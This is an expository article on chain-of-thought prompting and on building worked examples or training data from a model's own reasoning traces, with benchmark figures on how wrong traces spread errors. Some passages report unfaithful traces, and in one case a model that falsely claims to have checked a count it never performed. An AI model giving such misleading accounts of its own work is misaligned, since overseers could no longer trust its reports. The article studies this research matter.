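# Using a model's own reasoning traces in place of human-written examples, and the risk of confident wrong steps

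## What reasoning traces are and why people stopped writing them by hand

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a question directly, or it can write out the intermediate steps first. Those steps are a reasoning trace, which most papers call a chain of thought. In 2022 researchers found that traces greatly raised accuracy on arithmetic and logic problems. At first they elicited traces by writing sample solutions by hand and placing them before the question. Within the year other researchers had begun to let the model write the samples. This saves labour, but it also lets the model's mistakes into the material that a model then imitates or learns from.

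### One token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This loop never changes an earlier token, although the model may later write a correction.

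A trace therefore changes the text from which the answer comes. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Igniting Language Intelligence*, a survey of the field, put this into a formula. Let x be the question, s₁ an instruction to reason, r the trace, s₂ a phrase that asks for the result and y the answer. Then

$$P(r) = \prod_{i} p(r_i \mid x, s_1, r_{<i}), \qquad P(y) = \prod_{j} p(y_j \mid x, s_1, r, s_2, y_{<j})$$

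Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The model conditions the answer y on the whole trace r, so a false statement in the trace can influence the answer just as a true one can. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) illustrates this with the factorial of 5. The original trace multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 and gives the answer 120. When 100 replaces 120 in the trace, the final answer becomes 100. An early mistake can therefore lead the model to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

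Answers vary in how much they depend on the trace. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) changed its answer after reasoning more often than a model with 175 billion did.

### One problem, three prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) opens by asking how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. The prompt called for the answer directly and included one sample question with only its final answer, to show the format of the reply. The model answered 27 instead of 9. It had to answer without writing down any intermediate result.

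In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added one sentence after the question, "Let's think step by step." This is called zero-shot prompting because the prompt contains no worked examples. Their method runs the model twice. In the first run, the model continues from the added sentence and produces a trace. For the cafeteria question, a sound trace would start with 23 apples, subtract 20 to leave 3, and add 6 to make 9. In the second run, the model receives the question, the trace and a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and a short program takes the first number that follows.

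Few-shot prompting puts a few examples before the question. Wei and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The trace contains the steps to the answer: 2 cans hold 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. When this example came before the cafeteria question, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

Kojima and colleagues compared these ways of prompting on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family. They used MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school math word problems.

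| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with bare answers | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight hand-written worked examples | 93.0% | 48.7% |

One sentence that took no effort to write thus produced about four fifths of the gain from hand-written examples. The wording did matter, since "Let's think" on its own reached 57.5% on MultiArith, while "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8%, barely above the score for the question alone. All these scores come from 2022 models. The newer "thinking" models, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) covers alongside ordinary ones, don't need such a sentence to write a long trace before they respond.

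Wei and colleagues tested why writing the steps first helps, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. It solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 14.3% when the prompt included worked examples. To test whether the gain came only from the extra computation that more tokens allow, they had the model write a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem needed, before its answer. It scored 6.4%. To test whether the steps helped only by calling up relevant knowledge, they had the model write them after the answer, and it scored 6.1%. So for this model, the content of the steps mattered, and they had to come before the answer so that it could depend on them.

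With only an equation in place of a full trace, accuracy on GSM8K was 5.4%. On MAWPS, which has many one-step and two-step problems, the equation did help, raising accuracy from 43.2% to 50.1%, compared with 57.9% for full traces. Wei and colleagues argue that GSM8K questions are too hard to turn into an equation in one go, so the model benefits from working through them a sentence at a time.

Zhang, Yao and their co-authors describe a proof by Prystawski and Goodman that step-by-step reasoning helps when the training data consists of local clusters of closely related facts. If a model has often seen A with B and B with C, but rarely A with C, it can get from A to C by writing down B in between. This suggests why the method needs a capable model, since the model must already have learned those links. In Wei and colleagues' tests, small models wrote fluent but illogical traces, which often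 lowered their scores. A GPT model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K.

### What hand-writing costs

Wei and colleagues used the same eight short worked solutions for four of their five sets of arithmetic word problems. The fifth set, multiple-choice algebra, needed its own examples, as did the commonsense and symbolic tasks. Each time, someone had to choose or devise the questions and write out the reasoning, though Wei and colleagues described the effort of annotating a prompt as minimal.

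Reusing examples from a different task can sharply reduce accuracy. Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 worked examples from a commonsense quiz and then asked it MultiArith problems. It scored 27.0%, compared with 88.2% when the examples came from the right task and 78.7% when it was given no examples, only the prompt "Let's think step by step". The loss was smaller on multiple-choice algebra (31.9% against 39.0%), where answers have the same form as in the quiz, which suggests that much of what a model takes from an example is its format.

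The results also depend on who writes the traces. In Wei and colleagues' coin-flip task, the model reads that a coin starts heads up and who does or doesn't flip it, and must say whether it is still heads up. Three co-authors independently wrote traces for the same example questions. LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's traces, 77.5% with another's and 71.4% with the third's, but stayed near the 50% expected from guessing when the examples had no traces. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites the 28.2-point gap between best and worst as a reason to look for an automatic method.

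That figure is extreme and noisy. The 71.4% is an average over five random orderings of the examples, with a standard deviation of 11.1 points, so much of the gap may come from the order of the examples. On GSM8K, the same three authors' traces scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6%, and crowd workers' traces did nearly as well. An anecdote in Wei and colleagues' appendix may be better evidence that writing traces by hand is difficult. They wanted a prompt that would make a model reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors tried and failed, but a third wrote a prompt that got the model to solve the task perfectly. Nobody could have known in advance which author would succeed, and a team with only the first two would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

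A prompt needs only a handful of traces, but fine-tuning, which means further training on a chosen set of texts, needs a large collection. Wei and colleagues thought the cost of writing that many by hand could be prohibitive, and they suggested using synthetic data instead.

Generated traces can serve as worked examples in a prompt or as training data. In Auto-CoT, Zhang, Zhang and their co-authors prompt the model to answer some questions with "Let's think step by step", then place the results before the next question. Learning from a prompt does not change the model's parameters, as Plaat, Wong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, so a bad example can affect only the questions that share its prompt. A person can also read all eight examples and delete the bad one. Training on traces does change the parameters, so a bad habit could follow the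 model into every later conversation, and the collection is usually too large for anyone to read. Zelikman and colleagues (2022) therefore kept only the traces that ended in the known correct answer. This check requires questions that somebody has already answered, and Zhang and colleagues designed Auto-CoT to work without them.

### Three faults in a trace

The most obvious fault in a trace is a wrong final answer. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, Kelian has to read two recipes, one with 20 instructions and the other with twice as many. LaMDA's trace correctly gives the second recipe 40 instructions but leaves out the first 20, so its answer is 40 instead of 60. Anyone who has the correct answer can catch this. The rest of such a trace may be quite good. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces with wrong answers and judged 46% almost correct, apart from a slip in calculation, a misplaced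 number or one missing step.

A right answer can also rest on a flawed step. LaMDA was given a problem in which 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third of them go for a swim, and another third go into a cave to eat, and was asked how many are left. It worked out that 12 went swimming and 12 went into the cave, then answered 12. The answer is correct because the remaining third is also 12, but the trace never subtracts anything. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep this trace, and a model that imitated it on a problem with unequal groups would get the wrong answer.

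Wei and colleagues found few cases of flawed reasoning among 50 correct answers to GSM8K problems (two according to their main text, one according to their appendix). They warn against generalising from this, because it is much harder to reach a free-form number by luck than to pick the right option in a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives a far more extreme example. In a problem about how many bones a shark has under some invented rules, the model correctly answers 11 after a trace about canned peas and chicken wings, neither of which appears in the problem. The model was specially prepared and labelled "swapped", so the example shows only that a right answer can accompany a worthless trace, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

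The remaining fault is an answer that does not follow from the trace. Every step in the cafeteria trace could be sound, up to 3 + 6 = 9, and the next line could still give the answer as 27. In milder cases the trace contains nothing that could have produced the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that in 434 of 697 traces with wrong results on a counting task, the final number could not have come from the visible reasoning. One model, given 37 items, answered 36. Its trace showed no counting and was filled with assurances such as "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count". The list was not too long for the model, whose estimated capacity on the task was 119 items.

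Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, looked for mismatches of this sort in safety tests of three recent models, using a fourth model as judge. The rates ranged from 0% to 26% and were mostly higher when the model answered with a single multiple-choice letter than when it answered in prose. They also include traces that were incoherent or too thin to support any answer. The 26% came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which provides a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, so the summary may account for some of the mismatches. The true rates could also be higher, because the judge missed a fair number of the faults that Santano had planted to test it.

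Training can make this fault more common. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that models that handle images and text contradicted their own traces more often after reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

Even when an answer follows from its trace, the model may have reached it in some other way. Researchers call a trace faithful when its steps correspond to the process inside the model that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* documents unfaithful traces in thinking models too, though they are less common there. Faithfulness matters a great deal to anyone who reads traces to find out what a model is doing, but it matters less when a trace is used as a worked example, because the next model has only the text to imitate. The steps in a worked example have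 to be valid and support the answer, however the first model arrived at it.

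## Building a prompt from the model's own worked examples

Wei and colleagues wrote their worked examples by hand. For Auto-CoT, Zhang and colleagues took questions from the task itself and had the model write the traces and answers. Most later methods follow the same plan but differ in where the questions come from, which traces they keep, and what people still have to provide. Some need only questions, while others also need the correct answers to a hundred or more of them.

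### How Auto-CoT builds its prompt

Auto-CoT starts with a set of questions and no answers, and builds one prompt for the whole set.

1. Sentence-BERT, a small language model, turns each question into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into k groups. It picks k provisional centres, assigns every question to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Here k is the number of examples that the prompt will hold, usually eight.
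3. In each group, the program takes the question nearest the centre and sends it to the model with "Let's think step by step." The model writes a trace and an answer.
4. The program accepts this example if the question has at most 60 tokens and the trace has at most five steps, which it counts by the line breaks. Otherwise it tries the next-nearest question in the group.
5. The program joins the k accepted examples and places them before every test question.

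For arithmetic problems with free-form answers, the program also accepts a trace only if it contains the final answer. Zhang and colleagues added this rule because answers that don't follow from their traces turned out to be especially harmful in a prompt.

The grouping keeps the examples varied. A model often makes the same mistake on similar questions, so a prompt full of them could repeat that mistake several times. Choosing the question nearest the centre of each group also helps. In a test on MultiArith that used only examples with correct answers, the nearest questions gave 93.7% accuracy, random members of each group gave 89.2% and the farthest gave 88.7%.

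Auto-CoT doesn't check whether an answer is right. The limits on length work indirectly, because the model gets more problems right when they are short and have short solutions. Zhang and colleagues built the prompts three times with the rules and three times without, and counted the wrong traces. With the rules, the average fell from 3 wrong traces in 8 to 1.7 on GSM8K, and from 5 in 8 to 1.7 on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems. It stayed at 2.3 in 6 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no commonsense questions.

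So a GSM8K prompt typically still contained one or two wrong examples. In one, Sloane counts 100 customers entering a store on the first day and 50 more than that on the second, and the total by the third day is 500. The question asks how many she counted on the third day. The trace correctly gives 150 for the second day, but then gives the total of 500 as the count for the third day instead of 250. The example passes every test because the problem and the trace are both short and the trace contains the number 500.

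### Results against hand-written examples

Zhang and colleagues tested Auto-CoT on ten datasets with text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 model that Kojima and colleagues had used. They took the scores for hand-written examples from Wei and colleagues.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Hand-written | Auto-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Arithmetic | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic | 46.9% | 47.9% |
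| AddSub | Arithmetic | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice algebra | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| SingleEq | Arithmetic | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| CSQA | Commonsense | 73.5% | 74.4% |
| StrategyQA | Commonsense | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Last letters | Joining letters of words | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| Coin flip | Tracking a coin | 97.2% | 99.9% |

Auto-CoT matched or beat the hand-written examples on every dataset, but its lead exceeded one point only on AddSub and coin flips. Margins of a point or less could easily come from the details of a run. When Kojima and colleagues ran the same model with eight hand-written examples, it scored slightly higher on both MultiArith and GSM8K than it did with Auto-CoT. The two methods seem roughly tied, which is a good result for Auto-CoT because it needs no one to write a trace. On the two commonsense datasets, examples with answers but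 no traces did better than either method (79.5% on CSQA and 65.9% on StrategyQA).

With Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, the results were more mixed. Auto-CoT scored lower than hand-written examples on MultiArith (93.2% against 96.8%) but higher on AddSub (91.9% against 84.6%) and GSM8K (62.8% against 59.4%). However, *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (Shum, Diao and Zhang, 2023) cites Wei and colleagues for a hand-written score of 63.1% with the same model on GSM8K, which is slightly higher than Auto-CoT's.

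In *Enhancing Chain-of-Thoughts Prompting with Iterative Bootstrapping in Large Language Models* (2023), Sun, Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-3.5-turbo, a newer OpenAI model. Auto-CoT scored higher on GSM8K (78.1% to 74.9%) but lower on CSQA (72.3% to 75.0%) and StrategyQA (62.8% to 66.1%). Zhang and colleagues had counted the largest share of wrong traces after filtering in these two commonsense sets, nearly two in five. This may explain the lower scores, although Sun and colleagues generated new traces with the newer model.

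The version of Auto-CoT described so far needs all the questions in advance. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a version for questions that arrive in batches, which they tested with 30 at a time. The model answers the first batch with "Let's think step by step" and no examples, and the program stores each question with its trace. For each later batch, the program builds a prompt from the stored questions and traces, then adds the new ones to the store. From the second batch onward, accuracy on MultiArith was close to accuracy with hand-written examples. However, the program stores answers without checking them, and later answers depend on earlier ones.

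### How much work this saves

For GSM8K, Auto-CoT uses the same eight accepted traces for all 1,319 test questions. Rejected candidates require a few extra generations, but only once per dataset. Without Auto-CoT, someone would have to write the eight traces.

Over the ten datasets, Auto-CoT produced 69 examples. The hand-written prompts contained only 37 different examples, because five of the six arithmetic datasets shared the same eight. So the method saved people from writing 37 short solutions, which is perhaps a day's work. A team with a single task would save much less.

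The better argument for automation is that it could spare people trial and error. Shum and colleagues shuffled the hand-written GSM8K examples ten times, and the worst order scored 59.8%, 3.3 points below the reported average. They also found that these examples, which have three steps or fewer, worked well on simple questions and badly on long ones, while nine-step examples did the reverse. Auto-CoT saves people from writing examples, but it doesn't search for a good combination. To do that, a program would have to score candidate prompts, most directly by using known answers.

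### Methods that use known answers

Shum and colleagues' method, Automate-CoT, needs questions with correct answers but no human-written traces. The model generates a trace for each question, and the program keeps it only if its final answer matches the correct one. Zelikman and colleagues used the same filter to prepare training data in STaR. The program collects 100 traces that pass, then searches for the best four to eight to put in the prompt.

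The search treats the prompt as a row of slots. Each slot i has a list of probabilities pᵢ, one for every candidate example. The program draws I complete prompts T⁽¹⁾, …, T⁽ᴵ⁾ from these probabilities and measures the loss L of each, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct answers. It then estimates how the expected loss changes with pᵢ:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\left(L(T^{(k)}) - \bar{L}\right)\nabla_{p_i}\log P(t_i^{(k)})$$

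Here L̄ is the average loss of the I prompts, and tᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the example that filled slot i in prompt k. The program moves pᵢ a small step against gᵢ. This raises the probability of examples that often appear in better-than-average prompts and lowers the probability of those that often appear in worse ones. The method requires nothing from the language model except the probabilities of its answers. Shum and colleagues used a training set and a validation set of 100 questions each.

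On GSM8K with text-davinci-002, Automate-CoT scored 49.7%, compared with 47.9% for Auto-CoT and 46.9% for hand-written examples. Its average over eleven tasks was 70.6%, compared with 68.0% for hand-written examples. On the last-letters task, however, Auto-CoT scored 59.7% without any labels, while Automate-CoT scored 58.9%. Shum and colleagues also tried drawing examples at random from the checked pool. On GSM8K and CSQA, these random prompts beat the hand-written ones on average, but their scores varied widely. So the answer check accounts for part of the benefit, and the search makes the result more dependable.

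An answer check would keep flawed traces like the one for LaMDA's penguin problem. It can also waste many generations on hard questions, because the model may need several tries to reach the right answer. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) needs only one attempt per question because it includes the correct answer in the prompt and has the model write an explanation that leads to it. This is called answer-shown generation, as opposed to answer-blind generation, where the model has to find the answer itself. If the model has already seen the answer, reaching it gives no evidence about the steps.

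### Revising traces that failed

An answer check throws away the questions that the model got wrong, which are probably the harder ones. In Iter-CoT, Sun and colleagues tried to recover them. When the model's answer is wrong, the program tells it so and asks it to think more carefully, repeating this until the answer is correct. The program then asks for the complete solution again, so that the final trace draws on the whole conversation, and checks the answer once more.

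The model first solved 4,089 of the 7,473 questions in the GSM8K training set, and after six rounds of hints it had solved 5,726. Some of this gain would come from repeated tries alone, and telling a model that its answer is wrong also rules out that answer. Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of examples to see what each part of the method contributed. The scores below are GPT-3.5-turbo's averages over GSM8K, the last-letters task and a set of questions about dates.

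| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions the model solved at once | 71.4% |
| Questions it first failed, solved by fresh attempts | 73.5% |
| Questions it first failed, solved after hints | 76.3% |
| The same, with a final summary | 79.1% |

Harder questions made better examples even without hints, but revising and summarising added more. Across all ten datasets, Iter-CoT averaged 81.5%, compared with 77.7% for hand-written examples, but it scored lower than they did on StrategyQA (64.5% against 66.1%).

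This version needs known answers. Sun and colleagues also tested one that doesn't, in which GPT-4, a stronger model, judged whether each of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers was right. GPT-4's verdicts were correct 87.5% of the time, and the average fell only to 81.1%. But relying on a stronger model isn't an option for anyone already using the best one available. When GPT-4 also solved the problems, the version without known answers still did better than hand-written examples, by 91.6% to 89.5% on four datasets, while the version with known answers reached 93.1%.

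Iter-CoT selects challenging questions, while Auto-CoT selects easy ones. Auto-CoT has no way to catch a wrong answer, so it has to avoid questions where wrong answers are likely. A method with a reliable check can use hard questions and discard the wrong answers.

### Selecting by agreement when the answers are unknown

Without known answers, a program can still put the same question to the model several times and see how often the answers match. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting*, built a method called COSP on this idea. The model first writes seven traces for every question, with some randomness in its choice of words. The program finds the most common answer and drops the traces that ended in a different one. It then computes a normalised entropy, which measures how much the answers were scattered:

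$$H = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{a} p_a \log p_a$$

where m is the number of samples, here seven, and p_a is the share of them that gave answer a. If all seven match, H is 0. If four give one answer and three another, H is about 0.35, and if all seven differ, H is 1. A simpler measure is agreement, the share of samples that match the most common answer. Wan and colleagues found that questions with low H were much more often correct on three arithmetic datasets, so they preferred those as examples.

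They noticed that even a correct trace can make a bad example if it repeats itself. One trace correctly worked out how many good games John ended up with, but wrote each of its sentences several times. With this example in the prompt, Google's PaLM model answered a question about Henry's money by writing over and over that Henry had 11 dollars. COSP therefore gives each candidate a score

$$F = H + \lambda R$$

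and picks the lowest. R is the average similarity between phrases in the trace, and λ is 0.2. Both terms are first put on a common scale. After choosing the first example, the program adds a further penalty to candidates that resemble the ones it already has, which serves the same purpose as Auto-CoT's grouping. The model then answers each question seven more times with the chosen examples in the prompt, and the most common of all 14 answers wins.

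Wan and colleagues compared COSP with other methods on six datasets, giving each method 14 samples per question. On the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, COSP averaged 66.3%, close to the 66.4% for five hand-written examples and above the 55.9% for no examples. Auto-CoT averaged only 49.6%, and on MultiArith it scored 9.4%, compared with 67.2% for no examples. On the 540-billion-parameter version, COSP (83.8%), Auto-CoT (83.4%) and hand-written examples (83.0%) averaged about the same. Wan and colleagues attributed Auto-CoT's failures to wrong examples, which did more damage to smaller models and on harder tasks. Auto-CoT's success with GPT-3 therefore didn't guarantee that it would work with a weaker model.

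Agreement is an imperfect filter because if a model makes the same mistake every time, H is 0 and COSP will favour the mistaken trace. An older GPT-3 model solved 10.2% of GSM8K questions without examples but only 8.7% with COSP. Agreement among its answers was a poor guide to which ones were right. Starting the first stage with five hand-written examples fixed this. Wan and colleagues also warn about questions with only two possible answers, where random guesses will often agree.

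### Inventing the questions as well

Auto-CoT and COSP both draw on a stock of real questions, which a person who types one question into a chatbot doesn't have. In *Self-ICL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) had the model invent the questions too. The model receives a test question and a description of the task, then writes three questions that should be "new", "diverse" and "creative". It answers each one separately, and the program places the three questions and their answers before the test question. The method uses no human-supplied labels and doesn't filter the answers for agreement.

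Chen and colleagues tested this on 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection on which earlier models did worse than the average human rater. With text-davinci-003, another GPT-3 model, Self-ICL averaged 55.5%, compared with 53.2% for "Let's think step by step" alone. It scored higher on 16 tasks, tied on 2 and scored lower on 5. On a task about working out when someone was free during the day, accuracy dropped from 64.8% to 52.0%. Prompts with three real examples also averaged 55.5%, but those examples had no written reasoning, so this does not show that Self-ICL matches good hand-written traces. Self-ICL also loses much of Auto-CoT's efficiency, because each test question requires five calls: one to invent the questions, three to answer them and one for the final answer.

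*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced analogical prompting, in which the model is told, in a single call, to recall three to five relevant problems, explain their solutions and then solve the original one. For a question about the chance that both pilots on a plane get fish for dinner, GPT-3.5-turbo first wrote and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container. It then used the same multiplication of fractions to get the correct answer of 1/5. Because the examples can adapt to each question, unlike those in a fixed prompt, Yasunaga and colleagues expected the greatest benefit on varied problems such as those in MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students.

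On MATH, analogical prompting scored 37.3%, compared with 34.9% for five worked examples from the training set and 33.9% for "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, the corresponding scores were 77.8%, 76.7% and 75.8%. For programming contest problems, Yasunaga and colleagues also had the model write a short tutorial on the relevant algorithms before the examples. This raised GPT-3.5-turbo's success rate to 15%, from 11% with three hand-written examples. The method needs no labels, but the model has to write new examples for every question, so it produces many more tokens.

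Analogical prompting needs a capable model, because a weak one can't invent useful problems and solve them correctly. On GSM8K, text-davinci-001 scored 9% with analogical prompting and 11% with similar examples retrieved from the training set. The stronger text-davinci-003 scored 61% with analogical prompting and 57% with retrieved examples.

Even GPT-3.5-turbo often invented examples that were irrelevant or had wrong solutions. Yasunaga and colleagues read the invented examples for 50 problems that the model had solved and 50 that it had not. Among the solved problems, 6 sets of examples were irrelevant and 9 were relevant but contained wrong solutions. Among the unsolved problems, the counts were 10 and 12. The examples were therefore irrelevant or wrong in 37 of 100 cases, and the model still solved the test problem in 15 of those.

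### Relevant examples or correct ones

Yasunaga and colleagues believed that their method worked because the examples were relevant. *Relevant or Random* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024) tested this by changing a few words in the prompt to make GPT-3.5-turbo invent unrelated examples instead. On GSM8K, accuracy was 71.5% with relevant examples and 75.3% with biology questions, such as how photosynthesis works. On MATH, it was 33.3% with relevant examples, 34.6% with biology questions and 36.3% with unrelated maths problems. Relevant examples did better only on the five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, averaging 63.2% against 61.7% for biology.

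Qin and colleagues suspected that the relevant problems were harder, because a problem that resembles a difficult question is likely to be difficult too. They checked 50 invented MATH problems of each kind by hand and found that the model had solved 62% of the relevant ones correctly and 86% of the random ones. They then moved the invented examples from the model's output into an ordinary prompt and replaced the answers with GPT-4's, which were mostly right. Accuracy on MATH rose from 37.0% to 44.4% with relevant examples, but only from 39.2% to 40.0% with random maths problems.

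Relevant examples helped a great deal when their answers were right, but when the model had to provide its own answers, its mistakes cancelled the benefit. This suggests checking that examples are correct before worrying about how well they fit the question. Qin and colleagues went on to propose a method in which the model invents a few problems once, a person checks the solutions, and the same set is used for every test question. They report that it beat having the model write new examples for each question and took much less computation. The method needs a person, but checking a handful of solutions is much less work than writing them.

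### Growing a few hand-written examples into many

Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Prompting*, started from two to eight hand-written examples and had the model produce more. Their traces are short programs, so the computer does the arithmetic. In the paper's "backward process", the prompt gives a topic word and a number of steps. The model writes a trace with that many steps, then a question to match it. Writing the trace first makes the question more likely to have an answer. In the "forward process", the model gets only the new question and solves it three times. If at least two of the three answers match, the method keeps the question with the shortest trace that led to that answer.

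After 1,000 rounds, the program groups the surviving questions as Auto-CoT does, but takes the example with the longest trace from each group. The agreement filter partly protects against the extra mistakes that come with longer traces.

With four seed examples and text-davinci-003, Synthetic Prompting scored 75.3% on GSM8K, compared with 73.1% for the seeds alone. The largest gain was 15.6 points, or five more correct answers, on a 32-question task in which the model repeats words according to an instruction. On ASDiv, another set of word problems, the method made almost no difference. Shao and colleagues also tried a simpler version that invented new questions by imitating the seed questions. On the word-repeating task with two seeds, it scored 53.1%, compared with 71.9% for the seeds alone, because two of the selected examples contained badly formed questions. Questions written by a model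 need checking as much as the answers do. Synthetic Prompting needs no labels beyond the seeds, but someone has to write the seed examples, including their reasoning traces.

### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

Early prompts held about eight examples partly because GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once. Newer models can process far more, and *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) used the extra room for model-generated traces. According to *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, the model samples several traces for each question, and the program keeps the correct ones and fills a long prompt with them. This worked better than ordinary many-shot prompting over a wide range of prompt sizes, but it requires a known answer for every question in the pool. No one could reasonably write hundreds of traces by hand for a single prompt, so generating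 them makes such prompts practical.

A prompt may not need so many examples. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (*From Few to Many*, 2025) studied this on three BIG-Bench Hard tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model with a very long context. They measured accuracy with many random subsets of the examples and fitted a statistical model that predicts accuracy from which examples are present. They used it to estimate how much each example helped or hurt, ranked the examples, and tested prompts made from the top or the bottom of the ranking.

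On a task about ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 of the best examples did almost as well as all 42. On the other two tasks, logical deduction and identifying shapes, accuracy peaked with even fewer examples, then fell as more were added. For shapes, about ten examples from the top of the ranking produced accuracy at least as high as thirty from the bottom. Adding random examples to the prompt had seemed to raise accuracy almost steadily because a larger random sample is more likely to include the few examples that matter.

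All these examples had passed the answer check, so a correct answer alone does not make a trace useful to imitate. Wan and colleagues then used the five best examples as a prompt to generate new traces for the whole pool. The new traces did better than the old ones at every prompt size. Their method, BRIDGE, alternates between searching for a small set of good examples and using them to generate a larger, better pool. Like the answer check, the search needs known answers, because it measures the accuracy of each candidate prompt.

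### Reusing records of earlier work

An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps, leaves a record of what it did. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey, lists learning from past attempts among the ways agents improve. Auto-CoT's version for batches was an early, simple form of this. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps a collection of solutions and strategies and updates it as it works through a series of questions.

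Arabzadeh and colleagues built a fixed library of long reasoning traces that Gemini-2-thinking, a Google reasoning model, wrote for 59,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. For each new question, the program finds the three most similar entries and adds them to the prompt. A different model answers the question, so the traces in its prompt are not its own.

They tested this on the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 86.7% both without the library and with full traces. It scored 91.7% with pieces of 512 tokens. With traces that another model had rewritten as lists of likely mistakes and how to avoid them, it scored 93.3%, about four problems better than the baseline. Passages from the code-hosting site GitHub also raised GPT-5's score to 91.7%, so it is hard to say how much of its gain came from the reasoning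 in the traces.

The evidence is stronger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model. Its score rose from 53.3% to 80.0% with pieces of traces, but only to 60.0% with the best general text collection. Some of the gain may come from finishing within the 16,000-token limit. On one problem that Arabzadeh and colleagues describe, all eight unaided attempts broke off before reaching an answer.

Which model writes the library matters at least as much as how the program splits it. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, wrote the traces for the same 59,000 problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 45.0% on AIME, below its score with no library. The same traces lowered GPT-5's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 83.8% to 52.0%.

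## What wrong examples in a prompt do to later answers

Before settling on Auto-CoT, Zhang and colleagues tried using similar questions as examples, which had already worked for other researchers. For each test question, they looked up the most similar questions in the dataset, had the model answer those with "Let's think step by step", and put the results in the prompt. On MultiArith, however, this method was less accurate (82.8%) than using questions picked at random (86.2%) or hand-written examples (91.7%).

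GSM8K and AQuA, the algebra set, come with traces from annotators. With those traces in the prompt, similar examples did better than random ones on AQuA, by 39.7% to 36.2%, but only negligibly better on GSM8K, by 48.0% to 47.6%. Similarity alone was therefore not the problem, so Zhang and colleagues suspected the mistakes in the generated traces.

### Misleading by similarity

Zhang and colleagues had text-davinci-002 answer all 600 MultiArith questions without examples, and it got 128 (21.3%) wrong. It still got 33 of those 128 (25.8%) wrong with random examples in the prompt, and 60 (46.9%) wrong with the most similar examples. They called this "misleading by similarity". If the model fails a question, it has probably failed similar questions too, so the prompt contains the same mistake several times.

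The accuracy figures show roughly which questions the model got wrong. With similar examples, its accuracy was 82.8%, so it missed 103 of the 600 questions. If 60 of those were among the 128 it had failed before, only 43 were among the 472 it could already solve. With random examples it missed 83, of which 33 were among the 128 and 50 among the 472. Similar examples therefore did no more harm than random ones on questions the model could already solve, and the whole gap came from those it had failed before.

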